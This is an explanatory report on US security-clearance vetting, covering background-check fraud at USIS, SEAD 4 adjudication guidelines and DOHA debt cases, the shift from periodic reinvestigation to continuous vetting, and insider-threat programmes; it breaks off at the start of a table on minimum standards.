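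The complaint alleges that from March 2008 to September 2012 USIS managers had staff mark unreviewed reports as reviewed. Employees called this "dumping" or "flushing". At the end of the day, a supervisor would count the reports that reviewers hadn't reached and release some or all of them, using a program that could mark many at once. Staff ranked reports from 1 to 6 by risk and dumped the simplest first, which suggests they knew that skipping a review could mean missing something.

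The suit put the total at no fewer than 665,000 investigations, about 40 per cent of the company's work in that period, according to Federal News Network. OPM paid USIS $11.7 million in performance bonuses for fiscal 2008 to 2010, based partly on timeliness. OPM was badly placed to notice the problem because, under a separate contract, it also paid USIS to do the final review of many finished cases, including some that USIS had investigated itself.

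In 2015 USIS and its parent company settled by giving up at least $30 million that they said OPM owed them. The Justice Department noted that the claims were only allegations and that liability had not been determined. PIPS, the computer system in the case, is still in use, and DCSA plans to retire it by the end of September 2027.

Government Executive's *Top Contractor for Background Checks Charged With Fraud* (2014) reports that USIS had performed the checks on Snowden and on Aaron Alexis, who shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013. That doesn't show that a skipped review let either man through. A quality review tests whether the investigator followed the rules, and a file can pass without any sign of what the applicant will do later.

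### False identities and false careers

Applicants can also deceive an investigator who does everything required. Nada Prouty, a Lebanese national, gained American citizenship through a sham marriage, then passed vetting at the FBI and the CIA before pleading guilty in 2007. Her citizenship papers were genuine, so confirming them with the issuing office would not have exposed the fraud.

Remote work has also made it easier for an applicant to get a job and secretly have someone else do it. In 2025 Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, an American living in Maryland, pleaded guilty to a fraud in which he used false qualifications to get programming jobs and let someone in China do the work. One of the jobs was on a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration. Vong would have passed an identity check, but it would not have shown that someone else would be using his account.

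It is hard to know how common such lies are, because successful ones go undetected. British employers detected 71 per cent more job applications with serious false statements or omissions in 2013 than in 2012, according to Professional Security's *Fighting fraud inside and outside*, but the increase could mean that employers were checking more carefully.

### People who turn after joining

Martin and Mercer note that most known insiders turned only after joining. The best-known evidence comes from the Insider Data Collection Study by Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), the predecessor of the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA). Researchers examined about 120 insider cases from British public and private organisations and published the main findings in 2013. About 76 per cent of the acts were self-initiated, meaning that employees chose to exploit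 access they already had. Only 6 per cent involved deliberate infiltration, a figure also cited in *An outsider's perspective on insider risk*, a British police magazine article about Paul Martin's work.

The sample is small and mixes government staff with employees of private companies. Still, the 6 per cent figure suggests that checking applicants more closely would do little about most of the insiders who get caught. It doesn't show that checking them is pointless. Vetting may have kept the share of infiltrators low, since applicants whom employers reject never become insiders.

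Some causes of insider acts don't exist yet when the investigator examines an applicant. NPSA's *Understanding insider threats* (2015) lists poor management and ineffective grievance procedures among the factors that make an insider act more likely. Those are faults in the employer, so the investigator can't find them in an applicant's history. Foreign intelligence services can also approach people who have already passed vetting, and the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service's *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment* (2026) reports that they are increasingly doing so.

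David Smith became a security guard at the British embassy in Berlin in 2016. His wife moved back to Ukraine around 2018, and he later described depression and heavy drinking. During the pandemic he was often in a nearly empty building. He gave Russia his colleagues' names, birth dates and home addresses, and a British court sentenced him to 13 years and 2 months in prison. NPSA's *If you have people, you have an Insider Risk* notes that nobody can say for certain when his hostility to Britain began. A deeper check in 2016 might have found some sign of that hostility, but it could not have found his wife's departure or the empty embassy, because both came later.

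## Deciding whether to grant a clearance

When the investigation ends, an adjudicator reads the file and decides whether the government can accept the risk of trusting the applicant. DCSA, which also investigates applicants, makes about 85 per cent of federal national-security clearance decisions, according to its fact sheet (2025).

Every US executive-branch agency applies the same criteria, set out in ODNI's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), also called Security Executive Agent Directive 4, or SEAD 4. SEAD 4 took effect on 8 June 2017 and replaced guidelines that the Department of Energy dates to 1997. The CIA director had issued guidelines for access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) in 1980, according to *The Origins of SEAD 4*, a history by the law firm Tully Rinckey.

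SEAD 4 is still in force. The federal government moved medical marijuana into a less restrictive legal category in 2026, but that didn't change the guidelines, and people with clearances still may not use it, according to Arnold & Porter's *Any Re-Leaf for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants* (2026). On 27 July 2026, administrative judge Garcia (2026) applied SEAD 4's June 2017 text in refusing a clearance over drug use.

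### The thirteen guidelines

The guidelines reflect four broad worries: that a person has divided loyalties, that someone could put pressure on them, that they are unreliable, or that they will mishandle information. Many of the guidelines cover more than one.

| Guideline | Main worry | Example of a fact that may disqualify |
|---|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Divided loyalty | Supporting a group that uses violence to overthrow the government |
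| B. Foreign influence | Divided loyalty, pressure | Close relatives in a country whose government could threaten them |
| C. Foreign preference | Divided loyalty | Failing to report a foreign passport |
| D. Sexual behaviour | Pressure, unreliability | Sexual conduct that exposes the person to blackmail |
| E. Personal conduct | Unreliability, pressure | Lying on the vetting questionnaire |
| F. Financial considerations | Unreliability, pressure | Unpaid debts, or wealth with no known source |
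| G. Alcohol consumption | Unreliability | Drink-driving |
| H. Drug involvement and substance misuse | Unreliability | Taking illegal drugs while holding a clearance |
| I. Psychological conditions | Unreliability | Abandoning treatment for a condition that may impair judgement |
| J. Criminal conduct | Unreliability | A string of minor offences |
| K. Handling protected information | Mishandling information | Storing classified papers at home |
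| L. Outside activities | Divided loyalty, mishandling information | Working for a foreign organisation |
| M. Use of information technology | Mishandling information | Entering a computer system without permission |

Some facts are not enough on their own to deny a clearance. A second citizenship counts against an applicant only if it conflicts with American interests or the applicant tries to hide it. Adjudicators may not draw a negative conclusion from mental-health counselling alone, or refuse someone only because of how a polygraph examiner read the charts. They can, however, apply Guideline J, on criminal conduct, without a criminal charge, and Guideline I, on psychological conditions, without a diagnosis.

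### From a troubling fact to a decision

Each guideline gives the reason for concern, then lists facts that may disqualify a person and facts that may mitigate the concern. Guideline F has nine disqualifying conditions, including being unable to pay debts, being unwilling to pay them, failing to file tax returns, and living in a style that known income can't explain. It also has seven mitigating conditions. A divorce or job loss may mitigate the concern if the person then acted responsibly. Counselling that is working, a good-faith effort to repay, or documents that support a genuine dispute with the creditor may also mitigate it.

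The adjudicator then has to consider the applicant's life as a whole, favourable facts included. ODNI calls this the whole-person concept and gives nine factors for weighing conduct:

- how serious and extensive it was;
- the circumstances, including whether the person knew what they were taking part in;
- how often it happened, and how recently;
- the person's age and maturity at the time;
- whether they took part voluntarily;
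- whether they have since changed their behaviour;
- their motive;
- whether it leaves them open to pressure or coercion;
- how likely it is to continue or happen again.

Someone who ignored a hospital bill at 19 but has paid every bill since will usually fare better than a 45-year-old who is ignoring one now. But the factors carry no points, unlike the duties in the 2010 manual for grading posts. ODNI describes the result as an "overall common sense judgment". Either one serious problem or several small ones that together suggest poor judgement can be enough for a refusal.

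An adjudicator may grant eligibility only if doing so is "clearly consistent with the interests of the United States", and must resolve "any doubt" in favour of national security. This is the reverse of a criminal trial, where the defendant gets the benefit of the doubt.

Under Guideline E, refusing to give full and truthful answers will "normally" lead to an unfavourable decision. Correcting an omission promptly, before being confronted with it, is a mitigating condition. Honesty often decides drug cases too. ClearanceJobs found that denials over drugs usually involved people who hadn't disclosed their use, or who said they would keep using drugs because their state allowed it.

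Congress has limited adjudicators' discretion in a few cases. Under the Bond Amendment of 2008, no agency may clear a current illegal drug user or an addict, and no official can waive that rule. The amendment bars three other groups only from SCI, special access programmes and restricted nuclear data: people who have served at least a year in prison on a sentence of more than a year, people with a dishonourable discharge, and people whom a court or agency has declared mentally incompetent. Agencies can waive these three bars in deserving cases.

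Adjudicators also have options besides a plain yes or no. If a problem isn't serious enough for a refusal, they can grant the clearance with a warning. If it is serious but manageable, they can attach conditions, such as regular financial statements, counselling or restricted access. DCSA offers conditional eligibility under only five guidelines (sexual behaviour, money, alcohol, drugs and crime), according to *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, Jones's review of the official figures, written for a job board. A person whose main problem is dishonesty therefore can't get conditional eligibility.

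### Two men in debt

Contractors' employees can contest a proposed refusal before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), which publishes its decisions without the applicants' names. In June 2026 one of its judges, Mark Harvey, decided two debt cases eight days apart, both involving men without lawyers. He granted one clearance and refused the other.

Harvey explained in both decisions that the government must support any disputed fact with "substantial evidence", which can be weaker than the balance of probabilities. The applicant must then explain or mitigate the problem, and the government never has to disprove the explanation. Harvey quoted the Supreme Court's 1988 ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* that clearance decisions "should err, if they must, on the side of denials".

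*ISCR Case No. 25-01124* (Harvey, 2026) describes the man who succeeded, a 35-year-old project manager with about $123,864 in overdue debts. He owed the money on five credit cards and a loan against a house he rented out. His income had fallen from $136,000 in 2021 to $59,000 in 2023, but he had also bought a watch and an engagement ring, travelled to Africa and Mexico, and saved for his wedding instead of paying his creditors. He admitted that he had lived beyond his means.

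The man clearly met two disqualifying conditions, since he couldn't pay his debts and had a history of not paying them. Harvey then rejected most of the mitigating conditions. The debts were still unpaid, so Harvey couldn't treat them as old. The drop in income was largely outside the man's control, but the overspending wasn't. The man had received no financial counselling and didn't dispute what he owed.

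The remaining question was whether the man had made a good-faith effort to repay his debts. He had hired a debt-consolidation company in September 2024 and had paid it $1,600 a month since late that year. By the hearing, the company had reached settlements on four of the six debts and was making payments on them. The two largest, which totaled about $83,000, still had no settlement. Harvey granted the clearance anyway, noting that the man had held one since 2010 without any security problem, and warned him that he could lose it if he stopped paying.

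The man who failed was a 40-year-old video operations lead with 12 listed debts totalling about $70,003, some of them connected with a divorce (Harvey, 2026, *ISCR Case No. 25-01084*). Harvey decided five of the debts in the man's favour, including the largest, a child-support debt that he was reducing through deductions from his pay. The other seven came to only about $30,000.

Three of the seven debts made up most of the total. He thought his former wife should pay all or part of them, and he had chosen to let them disappear from his credit report. He said of one, "I just decided I'll wait the seven years." He had no proof that he had paid or settled the other four. Yet he had about $1,000 left each month after expenses and more than $100,000 in a retirement account. Harvey concluded that he hadn't shown why he couldn't have made more progress on the debts sooner.

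The man who got the clearance owed about four times as much as the debt that counted against the other man, and he had a weaker excuse. He won because he had a plan and documents showing that he was following it. It also helped that he had hired the company a year before DCSA formally objected to his clearance. But he hired it in the same month that he submitted his application, so he may have done it partly to keep his clearance.

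The first case also shows that judges don't read "any doubt" literally. The man's latest credit report still showed more than $100,000 past due, which would give most people some doubt. Harvey judged him on whether he was acting responsibly and had a realistic plan.

### How often the answer is no

The Department of Defense rarely refuses a clearance. In fiscal 2021, DCSA's adjudicators for the department closed 836,461 cases and denied or revoked 1,810 clearances, or 0.22 per cent by Jones's calculation. The total includes decisions on employment and building passes, as well as alerts about people who already had clearances, so this isn't the refusal rate for new applicants. The department had denied or revoked about 5,657 clearances a year from fiscal 2016 to 2019 and 3,793 in fiscal 2020, according to ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Denials and Revocations Down in 2020-21* (2021).

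Intelligence agencies have reported much higher rates. In fiscal 2015, the last year for which ODNI published rates for named agencies, the CIA refused 8.5 per cent of initial cases, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency 7.0 per cent and the NSA 6.1 per cent. The FBI and the State Department each refused 0.1 per cent, but both could drop an applicant during an earlier suitability review, and ODNI didn't count those cases as clearance denials.

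GAO audited ODNI's 2024 data and found that 42 per cent of the adjudication figures were inaccurate or incomplete. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, for example, reported 839 Top Secret decisions on contractors, but GAO found 142 when it checked individual records.

Financial problems are the most common reason for refusal in the available counts. They featured in 378 of 486 contractor denials in 2017, compared with 102 for personal conduct, 66 for drugs, 63 for criminal conduct and 33 for foreign influence. Some cases involved more than one reason, and all 486 people had earlier received an interim decision, so they may not be typical. Financial problems were also the most common reason in a briefing by DCSA (2021), with 1,823 denials and revocations, followed by criminal conduct with 1,309 and personal conduct with 1,211. The financial figure alone is higher than the agency's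 published total for fiscal 2021, so the two counts must cover different cases or periods.

Mental health problems alone almost never lead to a refusal. A fact sheet from DCSA (2024) covers about 7.7 million cases, of which 142,336 involved a psychological issue. Only 178 people lost or failed to get a clearance on psychological grounds alone, about one in 800 of those with such an issue. Another 1,165 had psychological concerns together with other problems. DCSA says it refused nobody solely for seeking care. The usual reasons for refusal were rejecting medical advice or avoiding treatment they clearly needed.

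The rate seems to have risen. Jones cites an earlier DCSA fact sheet showing 12 such cases among about 2.4 million decisions from 2012 to 2018. That is one in 197,000, compared with one in 43,000 in the newer figures. Neither count includes people who avoid a doctor because they fear for their clearance, even though untreated illness is more likely than treatment to count against them.

### How well the criteria work

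A low denial rate could mean that most applicants are trustworthy, or that adjudicators miss the ones who aren't. It is hard to tell which, because agencies don't give access to the people they refuse, so nobody learns whether those people would have done harm. Tracking what happens with people whom agencies cleared despite a known problem would be a better test, and the records exist because ODNI requires agencies to log every exception they make. Even that group would be unusual, since adjudicators had already judged its members to be the safer cases.

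Some guidelines are much easier to justify than others. Someone who has taken classified papers home has already done a version of what Guideline K is meant to prevent. Money is plausibly linked to spying, since Aldrich Ames was worried about debts and the cost of a divorce when he began. But many people have debts and never betray anyone, and neither Chelsea Manning nor Edward Snowden leaked for money. For Guideline A, ODNI concedes that there is "no positive test for allegiance", so adjudicators can only look for signs of disloyalty.

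Once the government has proved the conduct at a hearing, the judge presumes that it bears on the person's fitness for a clearance. So in the two debt cases, DCSA didn't have to show that people with overdue credit card bills mishandle secrets more often than other people do.

Consistency is another problem, because two careful adjudicators could weigh the nine factors differently. ODNI approved common training standards in its *National Security Adjudicator Training Program* to reduce this variation. Hearings give a rough idea of how much disagreement remains. Of 462 contested denials that DOHA decided in 2021, 127 (27 per cent) ended with the applicant getting the clearance, according to ClearanceJobs' *Top Reasons for Security Clearance Denial in 2021* (2022). Not all of those reversals were disagreements about the same facts, because applicants can bring new evidence to a hearing and may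 have spent the months before it paying off debts. A fairer test would give the same files to several adjudicators working separately and compare their answers.

### Sexuality as a bar

Under President Eisenhower's 1953 order, agencies drove gay employees out of government. The argument for doing so sounded plausible because gay people had a secret that could ruin them, which a foreign spy could use for blackmail. In 1950 a Senate committee had concluded that they were unfit for government work partly for this reason. Its main example was Alfred Redl, an Austrian intelligence officer who sold secrets to Russia before the First World War, but historians have since questioned whether he did it because he was blackmailed.

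The argument was partly circular. Exposure could ruin a gay official largely because the government would dismiss him, so the policy created much of the vulnerability it was meant to guard against. The policy also hid evidence that might have refuted the argument, since gay officials with spotless records had good reason to keep their sexuality secret. Defense Department researchers who studied more than a hundred Americans caught spying since 1945 found that only a handful were gay, and that their motives were much the same as the others', mainly money and resentment.

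The policy nevertheless lasted into the 1990s. In 1990 a federal appeals court upheld the Department of Defense's practice of investigating gay applicants more deeply, accepting its argument that hostile intelligence services targeted them. In 1995 President Clinton's Executive Order 12968 banned discrimination by sexual orientation in clearance decisions. SEAD 4 repeats the rule, and its Guideline D forbids any adverse inference from orientation alone. The guideline still covers sexual behaviour that shows a "lack of discretion or judgment", which adjudicators can interpret according to their own ideas of respectable conduct.

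This history shows that a criterion can stay in use for 40 years based on a plausible story and very few cases. It doesn't discredit the other guidelines, several of which have better support.

### Vulnerability or character

Defenders of adjudication reply that it manages vulnerability and doesn't claim to predict betrayal. Harvey writes in both decisions that clearance judgements concern "potential, rather than actual, risk" and that a refusal is not a finding about the applicant's loyalty. On this view, an adjudicator is like an airline doctor who grounds a pilot with a heart condition because the airline has no need to take the risk, not because the doctor predicts a crash.

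That is a fair answer to anyone who expects adjudicators to identify future spies, which no vetting system can do reliably. But the airline doctor has evidence that the condition makes a sudden collapse more likely. An adjudicator who calls debt or a foreign relative a vulnerability is also making a claim about what tends to happen, and needs evidence for it. Officials also cited vulnerability to defend excluding gay people.

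The two debt cases don't fit the reply very well either. If exposure to bribery had been the only issue, the video operations lead would have been the safer choice, because his savings exceeded his remaining debts. The project manager had almost $23,000 in retirement savings and far more debt. DOHA's Appeal Board has said that the financial guideline is also about self-control and judgement, which explains the results better. Harvey was assessing how each man dealt with an obligation, on the theory that the man would treat his duty to protect secrets the same way. Whether this modest prediction about character is accurate remains an open question.

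British vetting officers have fewer written rules. The government's vetting policy names broad concerns, such as dishonesty, unreliability and susceptibility to pressure, but has no public equivalent of SEAD 4's long lists of disqualifying and mitigating conditions. Officers judge each case on its merits and can recommend aftercare for someone they clear.

This gives a British officer more freedom to deal with circumstances that no list anticipated, but it gives an applicant less to argue with. The project manager could point to one numbered condition and to earlier decisions on what counts as a reasonable repayment plan, while a British applicant has no comparable body of published decisions to cite. Outsiders also have little evidence for checking whether British officers treat similar people alike. Greater discretion did not protect gay applicants either, whom Britain barred from its diplomatic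 and intelligence services until 1991.

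## Checking cleared people again

An adjudicator decides based on the facts at the time, but people's lives change afterwards. Governments have traditionally dealt with this through periodic reinvestigation, repeating much of the original investigation after a set number of years. The United States has almost entirely replaced periodic reinvestigation with continuous vetting, which uses automated record checks.

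### Reinvestigation at fixed intervals

Under the old American model, agencies decided whether to trust someone "every five or ten years", according to ClearanceJobs' *Customer Experience Takes Central Stage in Security Clearance Reform* (2026). The interval was five years for Top Secret clearances and ten for Secret. The news site Executive Gov reports that agencies also reinvestigated public-trust staff every five years. Britain and Australia still rely mainly on fixed intervals.

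| Level | United States, old system | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | 5 years | 7 years (Developed Vetting) | 7 years (Negative Vetting 2, Positive Vetting) |
| Secret | 10 years | 10 years (Security Check), or 7 for some contractors | 10 years (Negative Vetting 1) |
| Other | 15 years (Confidential) | 10 years (Counter Terrorist Check), or 5 for some contractors | 15 years (Baseline) |

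The weakness of this method is the gap between checks. If a problem is equally likely to begin at any point between checks, it will go on for half the interval, on average, before the next investigation starts. That is two and a half years for an American with a Top Secret clearance and five for one with a Secret clearance. A person who starts taking bribes a month after passing a check has almost the whole interval before the next one. People also knew roughly when the next check was due, so they could pay off a debt or stop using drugs before it. Britain partly fills the gap by having people with Developed Vetting complete a security appraisal with their managers every year.

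In practice the American gap was often longer. The Department of Defense stretched the Top Secret interval to six years in 2017 because investigators couldn't keep up. The backlog of investigations peaked at 725,000 cases in April 2018, according to *An Update on DOD's Struggling Background Check System* (2026), Justin Overbaugh's testimony to Congress as acting director of DCSA.

Much of the effort also went into checking people who had nothing wrong with them. The director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals said that 98 per cent of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. The figure comes from the *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the government's rules for protecting classified information.

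### Robert Hanssen and the weak recheck

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spent much of his career in counterintelligence, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in February 2001. That was long enough for four reinvestigations at five-year intervals. The Justice Department's Inspector General reviewed the case in 2003 and attributed his long success more to the FBI's poor internal security than to any great skill.

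In 25 years, the FBI never gave Hanssen a polygraph test or made him file a detailed financial disclosure. He put some of the KGB's cash into a savings account in his own name at a bank near FBI headquarters. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen had unexplained cash and might be spying, but nobody followed it up.

A shorter interval would have done little good if each check had been just as shallow. Hanssen told his interrogators that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. His account fits how little he did to hide the money, though a convicted spy's explanation of his own motives deserves some suspicion.

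### Aaron Alexis and the ten-year gap

The Navy Yard shooting of September 2013 did more than any spy case to discredit the practice of rechecking cleared people only at fixed intervals. The gunman, Aaron Alexis, received a Secret clearance in 2008 as a new Navy recruit, and under the old rules his next investigation was not due for about ten years. In 2010 police in Texas arrested him after he fired a gun through the ceiling of his flat. He left the Navy in early 2011 with an honourable discharge and a valid clearance, and the clearance helped him get work with a defence contractor.

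In August 2013 he told police in Rhode Island that people were following him and using a microwave machine to send vibrations into his body. The police passed a report to the nearby naval station. His employer briefly took him off the job, then sent him back to work without telling the government. He carried out the shooting about six weeks after speaking to the police.

A White House review in February 2014 called for the government to check cleared people continuously. Executive Order 13467 had already provided for this in 2008, so the shooting sped up an existing plan. The review also cited an Army trial that ran automated checks on 3,370 soldiers, civilians and contractors. About 22 per cent had unfavourable information in their records that had arisen since their last investigation and had gone unreported. The Army found it serious enough to suspend or revoke the clearances of 99 people,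 or 3 per cent of everyone checked.

The trial is good evidence that checks at fixed intervals were missing things. It doesn't show that any of the 99 would have harmed anyone, because the Army was testing whether people still met the clearance criteria.

### How continuous vetting works

GAO describes three sources of information for continuous vetting: automated checks of public and government records, information held by the person's own agency, and investigative work that officials do at set times or after a particular event. A case goes through six steps.

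1. The agency enrols the person. Staff sign releases along with their vetting questionnaire, which allow the government to keep checking their records.
2. Software compares the person's details with databases. ODNI's categories are terrorism, criminal activity, suspicious financial transactions, credit, foreign travel, public records and clearance status.
3. A new record, such as an arrest or an unpaid debt, produces an alert.
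4. An analyst validates the alert. The record may belong to someone with a similar name, or describe a debt that the person disclosed years ago.
5. If the alert is genuine and matters, officials gather more facts. They may ask the person to explain, request court papers, or open an investigation limited to that issue.
6. An adjudicator applies the same thirteen guidelines as for a new applicant. The agency may suspend the person's access before this decision.

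Suppose police arrest a technician with a Secret clearance for drink-driving. The arrest produces an alert, an analyst confirms that it is the same man, and DCSA asks for the police report and an explanation. If this is his first offence and he has begun treatment, he may well keep his clearance. Under the old system, if he had not reported the arrest, an investigator might not have found it until eight or nine years later.

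News of such an arrest increasingly comes from the FBI's Rap Back (Record of Arrest and Prosecution Back) service. The FBI keeps a cleared person's fingerprints, compares them with others in its database, and sends a notice when the person's criminal record changes. DCSA (2026) describes these notices as arriving in real time. Matching by fingerprint also avoids most mix-ups over names. But the service depends on police taking fingerprints and sending them to the FBI, so it won't report a caution, an arrest abroad, or a conversation like the one Alexis had in Rhode Island.

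DCSA began extending Rap Back to all cleared contractors in April 2026, after a trial. It started with people whose fingerprints it had received since May 2018, and will then add those whose prints have been on file with the FBI since June 2010. People with no prints on file come last. There is no date for them yet, and their employers may have to pay for the fingerprinting. This order is cheap and practical, but many of the people who have held clearances longest will probably be enrolled last.

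Staff also still have to update their questionnaire. DCSA (2026) told contractors in May that everyone with a clearance must submit a new one every five years. That is twice as often as before for people with Secret clearances. People with Top Secret clearances already had to submit one every five years, but a full investigation no longer follows.

### What people must report themselves

Cleared people are checked automatically and also have a duty to report. ODNI's Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3), in force since June 2017, lists what they must tell their security office between investigations. Everyone it covers must report personal foreign travel, normally in advance, and close continuing relationships with foreign nationals. People with Secret clearances must also report arrests, bankruptcy, debts more than 120 days overdue, and treatment for drug or alcohol problems. People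 with Top Secret clearances must report more, including foreign property, foreign bank accounts, a new spouse or live-in partner, and any unusual gain of $10,000 or more.

SEAD 3 also requires cleared people to report a co-worker's unexplained wealth, heavy drinking or refusal to follow security rules. These reports are only useful if the person who receives them acts, which did not happen when Hanssen's brother-in-law reported him in 1990.

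Self-reporting covers things that no American database holds, such as a new girlfriend in Prague, but it fails with people who decide to hide something. Record checks partly make up for that, because when an alert shows an arrest that the person didn't report, the adjudicator learns about the person's honesty as well as the offence.

### How far the change has gone

DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Investigators will still finish the reinvestigations that agencies had already ordered. The Council's quarterly figures show that demand had almost disappeared by the time the offering ended.

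| Quarter | Share of all vetted staff in continuous vetting | Share of non-sensitive public-trust staff | Reinvestigations scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025, Q2 | 70% | 6% | 7,716 |
| Fiscal 2025, Q3 | 70% | 10% | 2,811 |
| Fiscal 2025, Q4 | 72% | 27% | 1,364 |
| Fiscal 2026, Q1 | 74% | 34% | 337 |
| Fiscal 2026, Q2 | 74% | 35% | 100 |
| Fiscal 2026, Q3 | 78% | 54% | 73 |

Agencies enrolled people in national-security posts first, and the Performance Accountability Council considers that group complete. The main gap is among non-sensitive public-trust staff, all of whom agencies were supposed to have enrolled by September 2025. The Council reports that enrolment stalled at about 35 per cent in early 2026, when several large agencies had trouble scaling up. Enrolment then rose quickly. Some of the next increase may reflect a smaller total rather than new enrolments, because agencies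 are revising the size of this group after federal job cuts and the Council expects it to be lower. Low-risk staff are due to follow from September 2027, and everyone is supposed to be in the system a year later.

Enrolment figures also overstate how many people the system is checking. In 2025 DCSA's director confirmed to GAO that some enrolled public-trust staff were not being continuously vetted. The checks come in three stages, numbered 1.25, 1.5 and 2.0, each more comprehensive than the last. People in national-security posts are at 1.5, and the Council doesn't expect to move them to 2.0 until fiscal 2028.

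That move depends on the National Background Investigation Services, the computer system whose delays have also held up the new investigation tiers. At a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing (2024), a senator called the previous nine months of work on the system "literally" a disaster and warned that the whole reform would fail without it. Overbaugh told Congress in February 2026 that earlier DCSA leaders had given "too rosy" an account of progress, and he promised the full model by the end of 2028.

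The Council rates its own progress towards each goal. It lowered risk management, the goal that includes continuous vetting, from "Fair" to "Poor" in the second quarter of fiscal 2026 and left it there in the third. "Poor" means that a goal is falling significantly short of its performance targets or delivery dates. The rating therefore reflects late delivery, not a finding that vetted staff had become less trustworthy. In the same quarter, the Council wrote that the reform had "substantially improved" agencies' ability to find problems.

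### The number of alerts

Continuous vetting produces about 1.13 new actionable alerts per hundred people enrolled each quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council. These are alerts that officials need to act on and didn't already know about. DCSA (2025) counted about 4.18 million people under continuous vetting in fiscal 2025, so at that rate it would receive roughly 47,000 such alerts a quarter.

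The share of all alerts that are new to officials is less clear. The Council's supplementary metrics separate alerts that someone had already reported from those that nobody had, but only in a bar chart without printed values. The Army trial gives a share of people rather than alerts, so it can't supply the missing figure.

Figures from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) show how much the number of alerts depends on what an agency counts. Slides attached to ISOO's minutes for March 2026 list about 15,000 alerts among roughly 337,000 enrolled staff, apparently in one quarter. That is about 4.5 per hundred people, four times the Council's rate, perhaps because DHS included alerts that were already known or needed no action. In September 2026, DHS reported more than 500,000 alerts in a quarter, according to Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*. That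 would be more than one alert for every person enrolled in March. Either the second figure counts matches that nobody had yet validated, or one of the figures is wrong.

DHS classed 92 or 93 per cent of its alerts as low-risk in both sets of figures. Analysts still have to look at each alert to determine whether it is low-risk. A later section estimates how many false alarms to expect from such a system.

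Serious alerts take much more work. The Performance Accountability Council reported that pending investigations into issues raised by alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. Overbaugh reported that DCSA carried out about 7,600 investigations into specific issues in all of fiscal 2025. If the two figures cover the same kind of case, the pending investigations would take the agency more than three years at its 2025 pace.

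The Council gives DCSA's total caseload for that quarter as 121,000 in its main report and 152,000 in the supplement. The 27,000 follow-up cases may also explain most of the difference.

A backlog of unresolved alerts matters more than a backlog of applicants. A waiting applicant usually has no access to secrets yet, or only interim access. Someone with an unresolved alert may already have access, and the government has a specific reason to worry about them. Continuous vetting can find problems that periodic reinvestigation left undiscovered for years, but a backlog could leave those problems unresolved for months.

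### Contractors' complaints

About a quarter of the people DCSA continuously vets, or 948,000, are contractors. An estimated 35 per cent of their employers told GAO in 2024 that they had at least some trouble getting information about investigations into alerts.

By September 2026, the complaints had become more specific. Jamison reports that LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the contractor MANTECH, told a government advisory committee that unresolved alerts had stopped some employees from moving to new posts or programmes. She asked DCSA to say how long cases should take and to involve facility security officers, the company employees who manage clearances. DCSA replied that it was collecting more information on how it handles alerts, and that it sometimes had trouble reaching the people involved. Facility security officers could probably help with that, since they know where their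 companies' staff work.

Security officers have a related worry about a new online portal through which employees will report directly to DCSA. At the March meeting, one questioner pointed out that security officers help employees write complete reports and include facts that count in their favour, which reduces the need for follow-up. Companies must also tell the government about unfavourable information and signs of an insider threat, which they can't do if employees' reports don't reach them. DCSA had not answered by the time ISOO published the minutes in June.

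These complaints come from companies that lose money when staff can't start work, so they emphasize delay. Delays also hurt employees who are flagged by mistake, and they may not know why a transfer has stalled.

### Earlier warnings, fewer conversations

The main argument for the change is speed. DCSA estimates that continuous vetting identifies problem behaviour three years earlier in high-risk posts and seven years earlier in moderate-risk ones, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Those figures look high. Even if every alert came instantly, the average gain should be about half the old interval between reinvestigations, which is two and a half or three years for Top Secret and five for Secret. Late reinvestigations could explain the difference, but DCSA is also assessing its own programme. Continuous vetting does find problems earlier, and at least 31 of the 45 agencies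 that GAO surveyed credited it or its component checks with reducing risk, saving money or bringing some other benefit.

The move to automated checks meant losing the routine interview. In a Top Secret reinvestigation, an investigator talked to the cleared person and usually to people who knew them. Those conversations could reveal things that may not leave a record, such as a collapsing marriage, a growing hatred of a manager or a new set of friends. Automated checks show that a man owes $40,000, but not whether he borrowed it for his daughter's surgery or to gamble, or what he might do to pay it back.

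Many of the old interviews were brief, and their value is easy to overrate. The Council publishes figures on alerts but not on what routine interviews used to uncover, so nobody outside government can say how much information has been lost through the change.

Neither the Alexis case nor the Hanssen case clearly shows that continuous vetting would have worked. Rap Back could have told clearance officials about Alexis's arrest in 2010, but his Navy superiors already knew of it and he kept his clearance. The more alarming episode in Rhode Island involved no arrest for Rap Back to report. Hanssen's savings account would not have appeared on a credit report, though his cash deposits might have produced an alert if the bank had reported them as suspicious. The best warning about him came from a relative, and detecting his misuse of FBI computers required network monitoring, which is part of the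 insider-threat programme rather than continuous vetting.

Continuous vetting also changes who gets a closer look. The Department of Energy now reinvestigates people only when it can't resolve an alert or a self-report, its representative told the March meeting. It completed 307 Top Secret reinvestigations of contractors in the second quarter of fiscal 2025, but only 44 in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. Investigators can now spend their time on people with a known problem, which is sensible for arrests and debts. But a careful spy who pays his bills and avoids trouble with the police may never be interviewed again. An agency could keep routine interviews for the relatively few people who could do the most damage, such as administrators of its most sensitive networks. This would cost much less than reinvestigating everyone.

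## Setting up an insider-threat programme

Continuous vetting uses mostly outside records, so agencies rely on insider-threat programmes to monitor how people use their access at work. The 2012 minimum standards set out what every American agency that handles classified information must have in its programme. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2017) explains how to meet them, drawing on the Task Force's assessments of more than 85 departments and agencies.

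### The 26 minimum standards

The standards fall into six groups.

| Group | Number | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
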